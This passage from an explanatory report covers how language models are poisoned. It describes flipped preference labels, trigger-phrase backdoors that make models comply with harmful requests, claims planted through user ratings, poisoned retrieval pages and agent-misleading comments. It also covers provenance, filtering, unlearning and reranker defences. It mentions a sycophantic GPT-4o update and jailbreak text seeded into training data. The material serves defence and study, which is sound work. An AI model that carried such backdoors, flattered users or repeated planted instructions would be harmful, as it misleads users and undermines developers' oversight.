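|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Three flipped | 6 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Five flipped | 4 | 6 | −0.41 |

Further training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely, but limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If the training runs to completion, the odds of the true answer change as follows:

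odds after = odds before × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

The developer chooses β, and a smaller value lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the model originally gave the true answer four times as often as the false one. With five flipped labels and β at 1, the true answer is still 2.7 times as common as the false one. With β at 0.1, the false answer becomes about 14 times as common as the true one. Real training is messier, because the model also generalises from other pairs and training usually stops before this point.

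Flipped preference labels are hard to spot individually because they can look like honest disagreements. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference data is naturally noisy, because some comparisons are difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier researchers manipulated models by flipping just 0.3% of the labels.

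### Poisoning two stages of post-training

Researchers usually test an attack on one dataset while keeping the others clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both the supervised examples and the preference data of the same models. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests that ended with a particular phrase.

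The supervised data consisted of 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 in which the assistant refused a harmful request. The researchers added the phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added the phrase and swapped the labels. The developer in the experiment trained on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model without building a separate reward model. The table gives results for the smallest of the four models, Qwen3 1.7B.

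| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful compliance when the phrase is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training reduced the success rate to almost zero, but the backdoor remained dormant in the model. With about 22 poisoned refusal examples still in the supervised data, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs made the attack succeed every time.

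The researchers also trained models with a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning method called PPO. In these models, neither attack had much effect alone, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. The two together largely succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest.

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", in which each attacker appears negligible in isolation. That description fits the PPO results, but it fits the DPO results poorly, because poisoned preference data alone reached 92.8% there. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so adding them, as the researchers do to compare ways of splitting a fixed budget, gives only a rough idea of the total effort.

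The strong combined results came from using the same phrase in the supervised and preference data, as one attacker or two cooperating ones would. When the researchers simulated attackers working independently with different phrases, the attacks mostly did not reinforce each other. They used a clean reward model to score Llama 3 8B's answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. The average score was 1.14 without a phrase, 0.44 with the phrase from the supervised data, and −5.23 with the phrase from the preference data. Using both phrases gave about the same result as using the preference phrase alone.

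Clean preference training may protect less against a false claim than it did here. The clean pairs taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary preference data would rarely contain a pair that corrects a claim about one town's water. The slant from Chinese state media also survived fine-tuning on unrelated English instructions.

### Testing the stages together

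A developer who tests each dataset by training on it alongside clean data from the other stages could approve two datasets that are dangerous together. For example, a poisoned supervised dataset might pass its test, then cause trouble when the developer replaces the preference data. The developer therefore has to test the whole sequence again whenever a later stage changes.

Testing the final model is necessary but may not reveal which dataset caused a problem. To find out, the developer can retrain the model with every combination of suspect datasets and trusted replacements. With one suspect dataset at each of three stages, this takes eight training runs. Using small models would make these runs affordable, but the smallest model in the PPO experiments resisted an attack that worked on larger ones, so a clean result from a small model would be only weak evidence that a larger one is safe.

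A developer can also train a model without preference labels, which, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, leaves no labels to poison. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the model's answers and reward it for correct ones. Software cannot check most of the claims a propagandist would care about, so this method does not help with those.

Training changes can combine to cause harm even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

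### Planting claims through user ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim through ratings alone. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up only when it chose the false one. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 of these ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

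They then gave the model multiple-choice questions without the coin-flipping instructions. The share of answers that accepted a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the original request. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. About 100 planted ratings were enough for a measurable effect, and the model still accepted the false news in 73% of answers when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. As with backdoors, the number of planted items mattered more than their share of the data.

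The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. With up to 2,000 planted ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code. After 200 planted ratings, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained an insecure setting that the attacker had rewarded. Ratings seem better at making a model favour something it already does than at teaching it a new fact.

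The effect also depended heavily on the training method, falling to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones when the researchers switched to DPO. They describe these results as comparable to the main ones, which understates the drop. An attacker who could insert false answers directly and mark them as good succeeded 97% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 93% on open-ended ones. Restricting attackers to rating what the model writes therefore protects the model, though not completely.

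### Defending labels and ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences. In their attack, the false statement appeared word for word in the attacker's own request, so a simple defence would be to discard ratings of answers that merely repeat the user's text. Such ratings reveal little about the model's quality anyway. An attacker might respond by prompting for the false statement less directly, but would then have less control over what the model says.

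**Limits per account.** Much of the research on dishonest ratings concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by having people compare two chatbots' answers and vote. In simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), hundreds of dishonest votes improved a model's position, despite about 1.7 million real ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes limiting how often each account can act, based on what ordinary users do. If a developer counted at most five ratings from any account, an attacker who needed 100 would have to run 20 accounts. Such limits make an attack harder but don't prevent it, so they work best when accounts are hard to create.

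**Robust aggregation.** When many people rate the same answer, a developer can give each person one vote, so that someone who submits many ratings cannot outvote everyone else. This does little against the attack by Hillel and colleagues, because nobody else would rate the replies to the attacker's strange requests. Developers can instead look for accounts whose ratings differ from everyone else's, but this may exclude honest people with unusual views.

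Another approach limits the damage without trying to identify the attacker. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the fact that, in a simple class of models, flipping a label shifts each training adjustment by a fixed amount. This amount depends on how much the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The developer can then remove the pairs where a flip would do the most harm.

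The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the resulting model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the unaltered labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, a defence that removed such pairs reduced the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker steered the model towards a chosen target, removing the pairs improved the result by only 9.3% over a version that just kept the model close to its starting point. The most influential pairs are often informative, so in smaller attacks removing them could do more harm than the false labels. The developer also has to estimate the maximum number of flipped labels in advance. Most of the experiments used models far simpler than a chatbot.

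**Held-out human checks.** A developer can have trusted reviewers examine the model's answers and keep their judgements out of the training data, so that no attacker can influence both the training and the test. The reviewers also need the authority to stop a release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers said the GPT-4o update seemed slightly "off" before its release, but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well. To catch false claims, the reviewers would need to look up facts, since a well-written false answer can seem fine.

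**Delay.** A developer can also hold ratings for some weeks before training on them. This gives staff time to notice a burst of new accounts or similar requests and to remove all the ratings from an account that turns out to be fake. The reasoning is the same as for delaying Wikipedia snapshots, but ratings are normally private, so the public cannot see and revert bad ones as Wikipedia's editors can, and the delay helps only if the developer's own staff check for them.

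## Provenance, access control and repair in the training pipeline

After screening a dataset, a developer has to keep anyone from changing it before training. The developer may also need to find a particular document months later, because a released model is repeating claims from that document. Both tasks depend on records that are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### What a manifest records

A manifest is a list of everything in a dataset. Suppose a developer's crawler collected a forum comment containing the false sentence about the town's water. The comment's entry in a detailed manifest could look like this invented example.

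| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Address of a thread on a local forum |
| Collected | 14 May, by the developer's own crawler |
| Hash of raw copy | Fingerprint of the saved page |
| Processing | Text extraction, English filter, quality filter, paraphrase by a named model |
| Hash of processed text | Fingerprint of the paraphrased version |
| Approved by | Two named employees |
| Used in | Pretraining run 7, batch 412,006 |

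Every field in a provenance record can be correct while the text it describes is false. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes show only whether a file matches what its source published. They do not detect tampering before publication.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI systems, describes a case where hashes would not have helped. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules. A hash would only have confirmed that the developer had an exact copy of the malicious text.

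Hashes also offer little protection from someone who can edit the manifest, because that person can alter a document and then replace its hash. To make such edits detectable, the employee who approves the dataset hashes the whole manifest and signs that hash with a secret key. If someone later edits the manifest, this digital signature no longer matches.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the new version. It also recommends that developers check the database's certificate before each training run, and that they abort the run and audit the database if the check fails.

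### Which attacks each precaution stops

| Precaution | What it stops | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest with hashes | Unnoticed changes to a file after collection, if the manifest is safe | Text that was already false |
| Signed datasets and checkpoints | Replacement of approved data or weights | A dishonest signer, or a thief with the signer's key |
| Restricted and logged write access | Changes by people with no permission to edit | Misuse by someone with permission, though the log may identify them |
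| Review by a second person | An insider acting alone, if the reviewer notices | Two insiders working together, or a convincing falsehood |
| Vetting of suppliers | Suppliers with poor security or a bad record | A careful supplier whose own sources were bad |
| Separate raw and processed data | Unnoticed tampering during processing | Falsehoods in the raw data |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing data so that nobody can overwrite it, keeping copies in several places and checking the hashes regularly. The NSA also wants a change log that people can add to but not alter. It accepts that developers will sometimes have to delete old material, so someone must still be able to remove it.

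A second reviewer cannot read everything. Reading the 2.15 million supervised examples behind the chat version of Olmo 3, at one minute each, would take a full-time reviewer about 18 years. Sampling is feasible but unreliable. If a batch of 100,000 examples contains 100 false ones and the reviewer reads 500 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 39%, and the reviewer still has to recognise it as false. Review works better when the change itself is unusual, such as a large batch from an unfamiliar source. Review also has to cover senior staff, since Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls.

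Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls the vetting of data suppliers "Know Your Supplier". NCSC-NZ suggests contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and allow customer audits. Developers should also quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it to internal ones. NSA goes further and suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier could certify compromised data in good faith if the attack is hard to detect. The Phantom Transfer data, for example, got past a judge that had a full description of the attack.

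Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each example of synthetic data. They recommend particular care with text written by the model being trained, because subliminal learning worked best between copies of the same model. Phantom Transfer also worked between different models, so the record is worth keeping for all synthetic data.

Keeping raw pages separate from processed text lets a developer rerun the processing and compare the results. A difference could reveal that an insider changed the text or the filter. The developer can also apply a better filter later without recrawling the web, where many pages will have changed or disappeared by then.

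### Protecting the filters and the weights

An insider can attack the filter instead of the data, by swapping in a less accurate filter or corrupting the examples that developers use to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing the filter on known bad samples, which a working filter should catch. They also suggest dividing the work between teams so that few people understand the whole system, but concede that this could lead to worse filters and would concentrate power in those few people.

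To work out how accurate a filter would have to be, the two researchers consider a model with 5 trillion weights that trains on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. For 250 poisoned documents to survive, an attacker would need to supply 250,000 documents, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. The attack is harder than that percentage suggests. By the HALFLIFE estimate, an attacker who posts comments would have to try about 187 million pages to get 250,000 documents through ordinary curation. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the backdoor experiments.

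During training, software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Signing a checkpoint protects against a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, and they want regular checks that the model in use still matches the approved hash. Signing does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer then signs weights that are already poisoned.

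Tampering during the training run is harder to detect because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. An auditor could repeat the run and compare the results, but randomness in training makes exact repetition difficult. Saving the weights, data and settings at every step would help, but would take an enormous amount of storage.

### Training methods that limit unusual examples

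A developer can also change the training procedure so that a few strange examples have less effect. NIST lists several such methods. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers, which are programs that sort images or other inputs into categories.

One method uses a trimmed loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text:

loss for one token = −ln(probability the model gave to that token)

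Training with a trimmed loss ignores the examples with the highest losses. Suppose a model reading the sentence about the town's water gives "passed" a probability of 60% and "failed" 20%. The losses for the two words are 0.51 and 1.61. If each of the sentence's nine words is one token and the other eight have equal losses in both versions, the average loss of the false version, with "failed", is only 0.12 higher. A random token with a probability of 1 in 50,000 has a loss of 10.8. Trimming would therefore remove gibberish long before it removed the false sentence. It might also remove the laboratory's table of results before the false sentence, because tables of figures are hard to predict.

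Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change the outcome of training, usually by capping its influence and adding random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that

P(outcome with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the document)

The developer chooses ε, and a lower value gives more protection. When ε is 0.1, one document can make an outcome at most 11% more likely. For 250 documents, the exponent is 250 times larger, so the limit becomes a factor of about 72 billion, which gives no protection. NIST adds that models trained this way may be less accurate.

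Another approach divides the data into parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on the answer. If 80 of 100 models give the true answer and 20 the false one, an attacker must change at least 30 votes to force a tie. That takes at least 30 poisoned documents, because each document affects only one model. However, 250 documents distributed at random would reach about 92 of the models. The developer also has to train and run 100 models, each trained on only a hundredth of the data. NCSC-NZ acknowledges that combining models takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

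Well-written falsehoods defeat these methods because the methods look for examples that differ from the rest. If 40 of the 50 documents about one town's water repeat the false claim, the ten accurate ones are the outliers. NIST cites a proof that any defence has limits against poisoning aimed at a whole group of similar inputs, such as questions about the town's water.

### Tracing a false claim in a released model

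Suppose users discover in the autumn that a released model generates the claim that the water failed its safety test. The developer turns off web search, gets the same answer, and concludes that the claim is in the weights.

With good records, the developer can search the exact version of the corpus that the model trained on. The search finds 240 documents containing the claim, most of them comments posted in the same week in May. The manifest links paraphrased documents to their originals, so the developer can also find reworded copies. The developer then looks up other text from the same accounts and finds two more false claims that nobody had reported. The training records show that a smaller model trained on the same documents, and when each run used them.

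The records do not prove that these documents caused the answer. Data attribution means linking a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and Banerjee and Aarne list finding the examples behind a known bad behaviour as an important open problem. An ordinary text search may be enough to find the examples behind a claim about a named town, but a preference planted with Phantom Transfer would leave no incriminating phrase to search for.

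Without records, the developer may still have a corpus but not know whether this model was trained on it. Crawling the web again would miss comments that moderators have since deleted. The developer could prompt the base model with the opening words of suspected pages, as DFRLab did, but the model might fail to complete a page it was trained on. The developer also could not quickly find out which other models are affected. The developer could still train the model to give the right answer, because that requires knowing only the claim.

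### Four ways to repair the model

| Repair | Cost | Effect on the released model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the source from the next corpus | Low | None | Copies may remain elsewhere |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Moderate for post-training, very high for pretraining | Replaces it | Documents that the developer missed |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Low | Changes its answers | The claim may persist or return |
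| Unlearning | Usually far below full retraining | Tries to remove the documents' influence | Fails when too few of the documents are known |

The developer should drop the source from the training data in any case, since the next model would otherwise learn the claim again. The developer also has to look for copies of the claim on other sites and in synthetic data that the old model generated.

**Retraining from an earlier checkpoint** works well if the false examples came in during post-training. The developer can return to the base model and repeat post-training without them, which takes far less computing power than pretraining.

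Returning to an earlier checkpoint saves much less if the documents were in the pretraining data, because developers normally shuffle it. Suppose the claim was in 300 documents scattered at random through the run, and the developer saved a checkpoint after every 1% of training. The chance that even the first checkpoint predates all 300 documents is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Going back to the halfway point would leave the influence of about 150 documents. Removing all of it would almost certainly mean restarting training, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be financially catastrophic for a leading developer.

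Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch can plant a backdoor again if some of the poisoned data remains unidentified. In this example the developer found 240 of the 300 documents, so 60 would stay in the corpus. That might be too few to matter, since 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, but a claim with little competition could need fewer.

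**Corrective fine-tuning** trains the existing model on accurate text about the subject. The method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts could in principle implant true ones just as easily. Even unrelated clean data can help, as it did against the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

After fine-tuning, a model may answer correctly while the false claim lies dormant in its weights, like the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that post-training can suppress obvious forms of political bias while subtler patterns remain. The developer should test the correction with indirect questions and in other languages, and check that the model hasn't started bringing up the town's water in unrelated conversations, a side effect that Slocum and colleagues observed.

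**Unlearning** adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. Ideally, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the result is equivalent to a model that never trained on that data. Researchers first developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete specific records and the company knows which ones they are. After a poisoning attack, the developer may have found only some of the documents. Researchers measure this with a ratio:

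γ = poisoned examples identified ÷ all poisoned examples

According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse as γ falls below 0.8, and fail against large-scale poisoning. The developer in this example is exactly at 0.8 but cannot know this, because the total is unknown.

Unlearning can also harm the rest of the model. Schoepf and Foster's method reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. Some methods can run on a modest budget. *RapidUn* (2025) works on deliberately poisoned versions of two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. It trains only a small LoRA addition and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged.

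Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies malicious unlearning requests designed to change a model's reasoning and answers. A developer who acted on every complaint about a "planted" claim could remove accurate information.

The best evidence for filtering out unwanted text before pretraining still comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted further training far better than models treated after pretraining. This resistance matters most for models that customers can fine-tune. No developer would restart pretraining over a single claim about a town's water. Fine-tuning the current model and removing the source documents from the next corpus would be a sensible compromise.

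### Official guidance and actual practice

OWASP lists ten measures against poisoning, including tracking where data came from and how it has changed, vetting suppliers, keeping every version of a dataset and watching the training loss for anomalies. Watching the loss could reveal a flood of gibberish but would probably miss the false sentence, for the same reason that trimming does. OWASP also recommends storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it. This makes repair much easier, but the model can still repeat a false entry until someone deletes it.

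NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Data added to counter a false claim about the town's water would probably have to be about the water too. NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods. It advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

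The United States still lacks detailed guidance for the companies that train models. NIST plans to include controls for developers in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), a project to adapt its general security controls to AI. By October 2026, when the project got its present name, NIST had released a concept paper and a draft outline about predictive AI. NIST (2026) put the document for developers fourth in its planned order of publication.

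Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection, the lowest against criminal groups and insiders and the highest against the most capable states. They also propose that the US government fund trial attacks on AI companies, help the companies share information about threats, and pay for research on detecting tampering.

There is little public information about how many of these precautions large developers already take. Banerjee and Aarne offer their own judgements rather than survey results. They say that developers routinely save checkpoints and record the loss at each one, which would make some rollbacks possible. They also say that many security measures slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and that companies probably check post-training data less rigorously than web data.

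More is known about open projects such as Olmo and Pythia, which publish their data, tools and checkpoints. Outsiders can use these to test how well tracing and retraining work, but not to determine whether a company with a private corpus could find the forum comment about the water.

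## How a misleading page reaches an answer through search

When a chatbot searches the web, its software fetches pages after the user has asked a question, so none of the checks before training apply to those pages. The chatbot can therefore repeat a false claim that someone published that morning, even if the developer screened the training corpus and signed every file in it.

### From the question to the answer

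Suppose a user asks whether the town's water is safe to drink. The chatbot's software turns the question into one or more search queries. The index may contain millions of texts, so the software needs a fast way to compare them with a query. Many systems compute an embedding of each text in advance, and an embedding of the query when it arrives. A program called a retriever then scores each text:

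similarity = (q · t) ÷ (|q| × |t|)

Here q and t are the embeddings of the query and the text. The program calculates q · t by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings keeps the score between −1 and 1, and a score near 1 means the query and text are very similar in meaning. Web search engines also use other signals, such as links.

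The retriever passes the highest-scoring texts, perhaps 100, to a reranker, a slower model that processes the query together with each text and so can predict more accurately whether the text answers the question. The software then puts the best few texts, often about five, into the context of the AI model that writes the answer from them.

In this invented example, the retriever passes on three documents and the reranker keeps two.

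| Document | Retriever's score | Reranker's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post with the false claim | 0.86 | 0.79 | Reaches the model |
| Newspaper report on the water test | 0.81 | 0.90 | Reaches the model |
| Town's page on paying water bills | 0.78 | 0.10 | Reranker drops it |
| Laboratory's table of results | 0.49 | None | Retriever leaves it out |

The laboratory's table is the best evidence, but it is mostly numbers and doesn't closely resemble the question, so the retriever doesn't pass it to the reranker. The reranker can only rank the documents it receives. Neither the retriever nor the reranker checks whether a document is true.

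### The two conditions for a planted page

The reference attack on such systems comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers identified two conditions that a planted text must meet. The software has to retrieve it for the question, and the model has to adopt its claim, meaning that it gives the attacker's answer when the text is in its context. The chance of success is the product of the two:

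P(false answer) = P(text is retrieved) × P(claim is adopted, if the text is retrieved)

If the software retrieves the false blog post for 40% of questions about the town's water, and the model repeats the claim in 70% of those cases, then 28% of the answers will be false. Halving either percentage would halve the share of false answers.

A search system can retrieve a text that contains no false answer for the model to repeat. Earlier researchers had made strings of random characters that retrievers selected for all kinds of questions, but the strings made no claims. A copy of the user's question would also score very highly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one to match the question and one to state the false answer.

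One test of the attack used a database of 2,681,468 texts, with five planted texts for each targeted question. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of these questions, although the simulated attacker had no other access to the database and none to the retriever or the model. Five other attack methods each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

The five planted texts made up about 1/536,000 of the database. A large database offers little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the other texts that resemble the question it targets.

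The researchers put the texts in the database themselves, so these results cover only what happens after that. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get a page into the search index. Zou and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how many Wikipedia articles an attacker could alter, but it applies much less to live search than to databases built from periodic snapshots. An employee who can add files to a company's internal database has a much easier task. The attackers in the experiments also knew which question they were targeting, while real users phrase their questions in many ways.

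### What a reranker removes

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, point out that commercial systems commonly use a reranker, which earlier attacks had overlooked. They tested several attacks on 500 questions, with and without a reranker. For each question, they planted five malicious texts, and the software gave the model five texts in total. They had trained the reranker on 1,000 other questions, without any malicious texts.

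The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, with the MiniLM reranker. The researchers' retrieval scores also show how many of the five texts retrieved for the model were planted, on average.

| Planted text | Success without reranker | Planted texts among the five | Success with reranker | Planted texts among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 67.2% | 3.8 | 2.4% | 0.0 |
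| Claim that the correct answer is outdated | 85.8% | 4.7 | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 4.6 | 34.8% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary false text | 37.0% | 1.4 | 27.6% | 0.9 |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 4.9 | 63.0% | 2.8 |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 4.8 | 72.2% | 4.2 |

The reranker almost eliminated hidden instructions and halved the success of PoisonedRAG. Yang and colleagues explain that it can detect a question inserted into a passage where it doesn't fit. They also found that adding the user's question to every candidate before reranking largely cancels the advantage of texts that already contain it. When there was no attack, the reranker raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%.

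The reranker helped least against ordinary false text, which another model had written without optimizing it for retrieval. Of the six, this is the closest to a typical misleading web page. Such a page is harder to retrieve, but the reranker is unlikely to reject it, since it answers the question.

For their new attack, Yang and colleagues had a model write texts that resembled a clear, confident encyclopedia entry on the question. These texts succeeded 63.0% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could raise this to 72.2% by changing about 1.3% of the characters. Planting one text instead of five succeeded 58.6% of the time, or 31.6% on another set of questions. A reranker can't simply penalise clear and direct writing, because good pages are also clear and direct.

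All the models in these tests were small, and they often answered incorrectly even without an attack, when their accuracy was 37.4%. A larger model might be misled by fewer of the planted claims that reach it, but the reranker would let through just as many.

### Data voids

A false page is more likely to be retrieved in a data void, where it has few pages to compete with. Software that fetches the five best matches usually returns five pages even if all of them are poor. If 200 reliable pages answer a question well, a false page has to outrank at least 196 of them to make the top five. If only three reliable pages exist, the false page can rank below all three and still be returned, as long as no more than one other page outranks it.

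Data voids often form around breaking news, before reporters have established what happened, and around obscure people and places. A void in one language may not exist in another. Anyone can create one by inventing a name or asking a question that nobody has asked before. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* covers a reporter who tricked ChatGPT this way. The topic, how well technology journalists eat hot dogs, probably had few reliable pages.

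### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a data void to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the skin around the eyes.

The name first appeared in a blog post on 16 March 2024. The team published another blog post and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints appeared on 26 April and 6 May.

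Anyone who read the preprints would have noticed that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), lists fictional authors from a fictional university. Its methods section describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals". The paper defines blue light by a range of wavelengths that actually runs from green to red, and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding "its work in advanced trickery".

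Chatbots were already describing bixonimania in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the condition, and others were about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

Users who only described their symptoms were less likely to hear about bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and raised bixonimania only after she ruled out other explanations and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens. The fake pages dominated searches for the name, but competed with real medical pages in searches for sore eyes.

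The first preprint came out only at the end of April, and the second came out later. The April answers therefore probably relied mostly on the blog posts, although later answers may have drawn on the preprints. This timing complicates the usual account that chatbots missed obvious jokes.

Human researchers missed the jokes too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). It cited a preprint and stated that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the article in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026.

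Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, which is plausible, though she gives no measurements. A system that looked for confirmation in a second source would have found a journal article by real doctors, but the article's only basis for the claim was the fake research.

### Why the speed points to search

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers mainly to Common Crawl, which would mean that the models learned about bixonimania in training. She also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, which better explains the April answers. Those answers came at most about six weeks after the first blog post, and training and releasing a model usually takes much longer. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, seven months after its training data ended.

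A handful of blog posts would give a model very little text to learn from during training. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact, even with training that concentrated on it. With search, one misleading page may be enough to affect an answer, and a search engine can list a new page within days.

This is still an inference, because a chatbot can also make up a plausible description of an unfamiliar word, especially if the question already mentions blue light and eyelids. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

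The claim could return later as training data. The preprint server did not withdraw *Bixonimania* until 10 April 2026, so crawlers had almost two years to copy it. A corpus built from 2025 crawls could contain the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* article, but hardly anything that contradicts them.

Corpora that include pages from after April 2026 should be safer, because *Nature* reported the experiment that month and other publications followed. These reports also filled the data void. Several chatbots soon corrected their answers, and that speed again suggests that they were using search.

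### Short comments on popular pages

Attackers can add text to a page that already ranks highly in search results instead of trying to get their own page to rank. In June 2026, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University examined this method in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and combine the findings into a long report with citations.

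404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that researchers found 13 words on a site such as Reddit, Quora or Wikipedia were often enough to put spam or scams into an agent's output. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* reports that the planted recommendation appeared in 38% to 51% of sessions. The researchers describe the 13 words as retrieved text, so these figures may mostly measure how often agents adopt a comment they have retrieved, not how often they retrieve it.

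A misleading comment can rank well in search for a similar reason that it can pass a quality filter. The search engine ranks the whole discussion, so a comment written today benefits from the years of useful posts around it. Shifting a small model's brand preference during pretraining took the equivalent of about 10,000 short comments, but an agent searching the web may be swayed by reading only one.

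Running many searches also gives an agent more chances to find the comment. If 20 independent searches each have a 5% chance of returning the discussion, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But the agent also finds more pages that could contradict the comment.

A comment can mislead an agent even when there is no attacker. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an old Reddit joke, according to Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*.

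### Pages written to be cited

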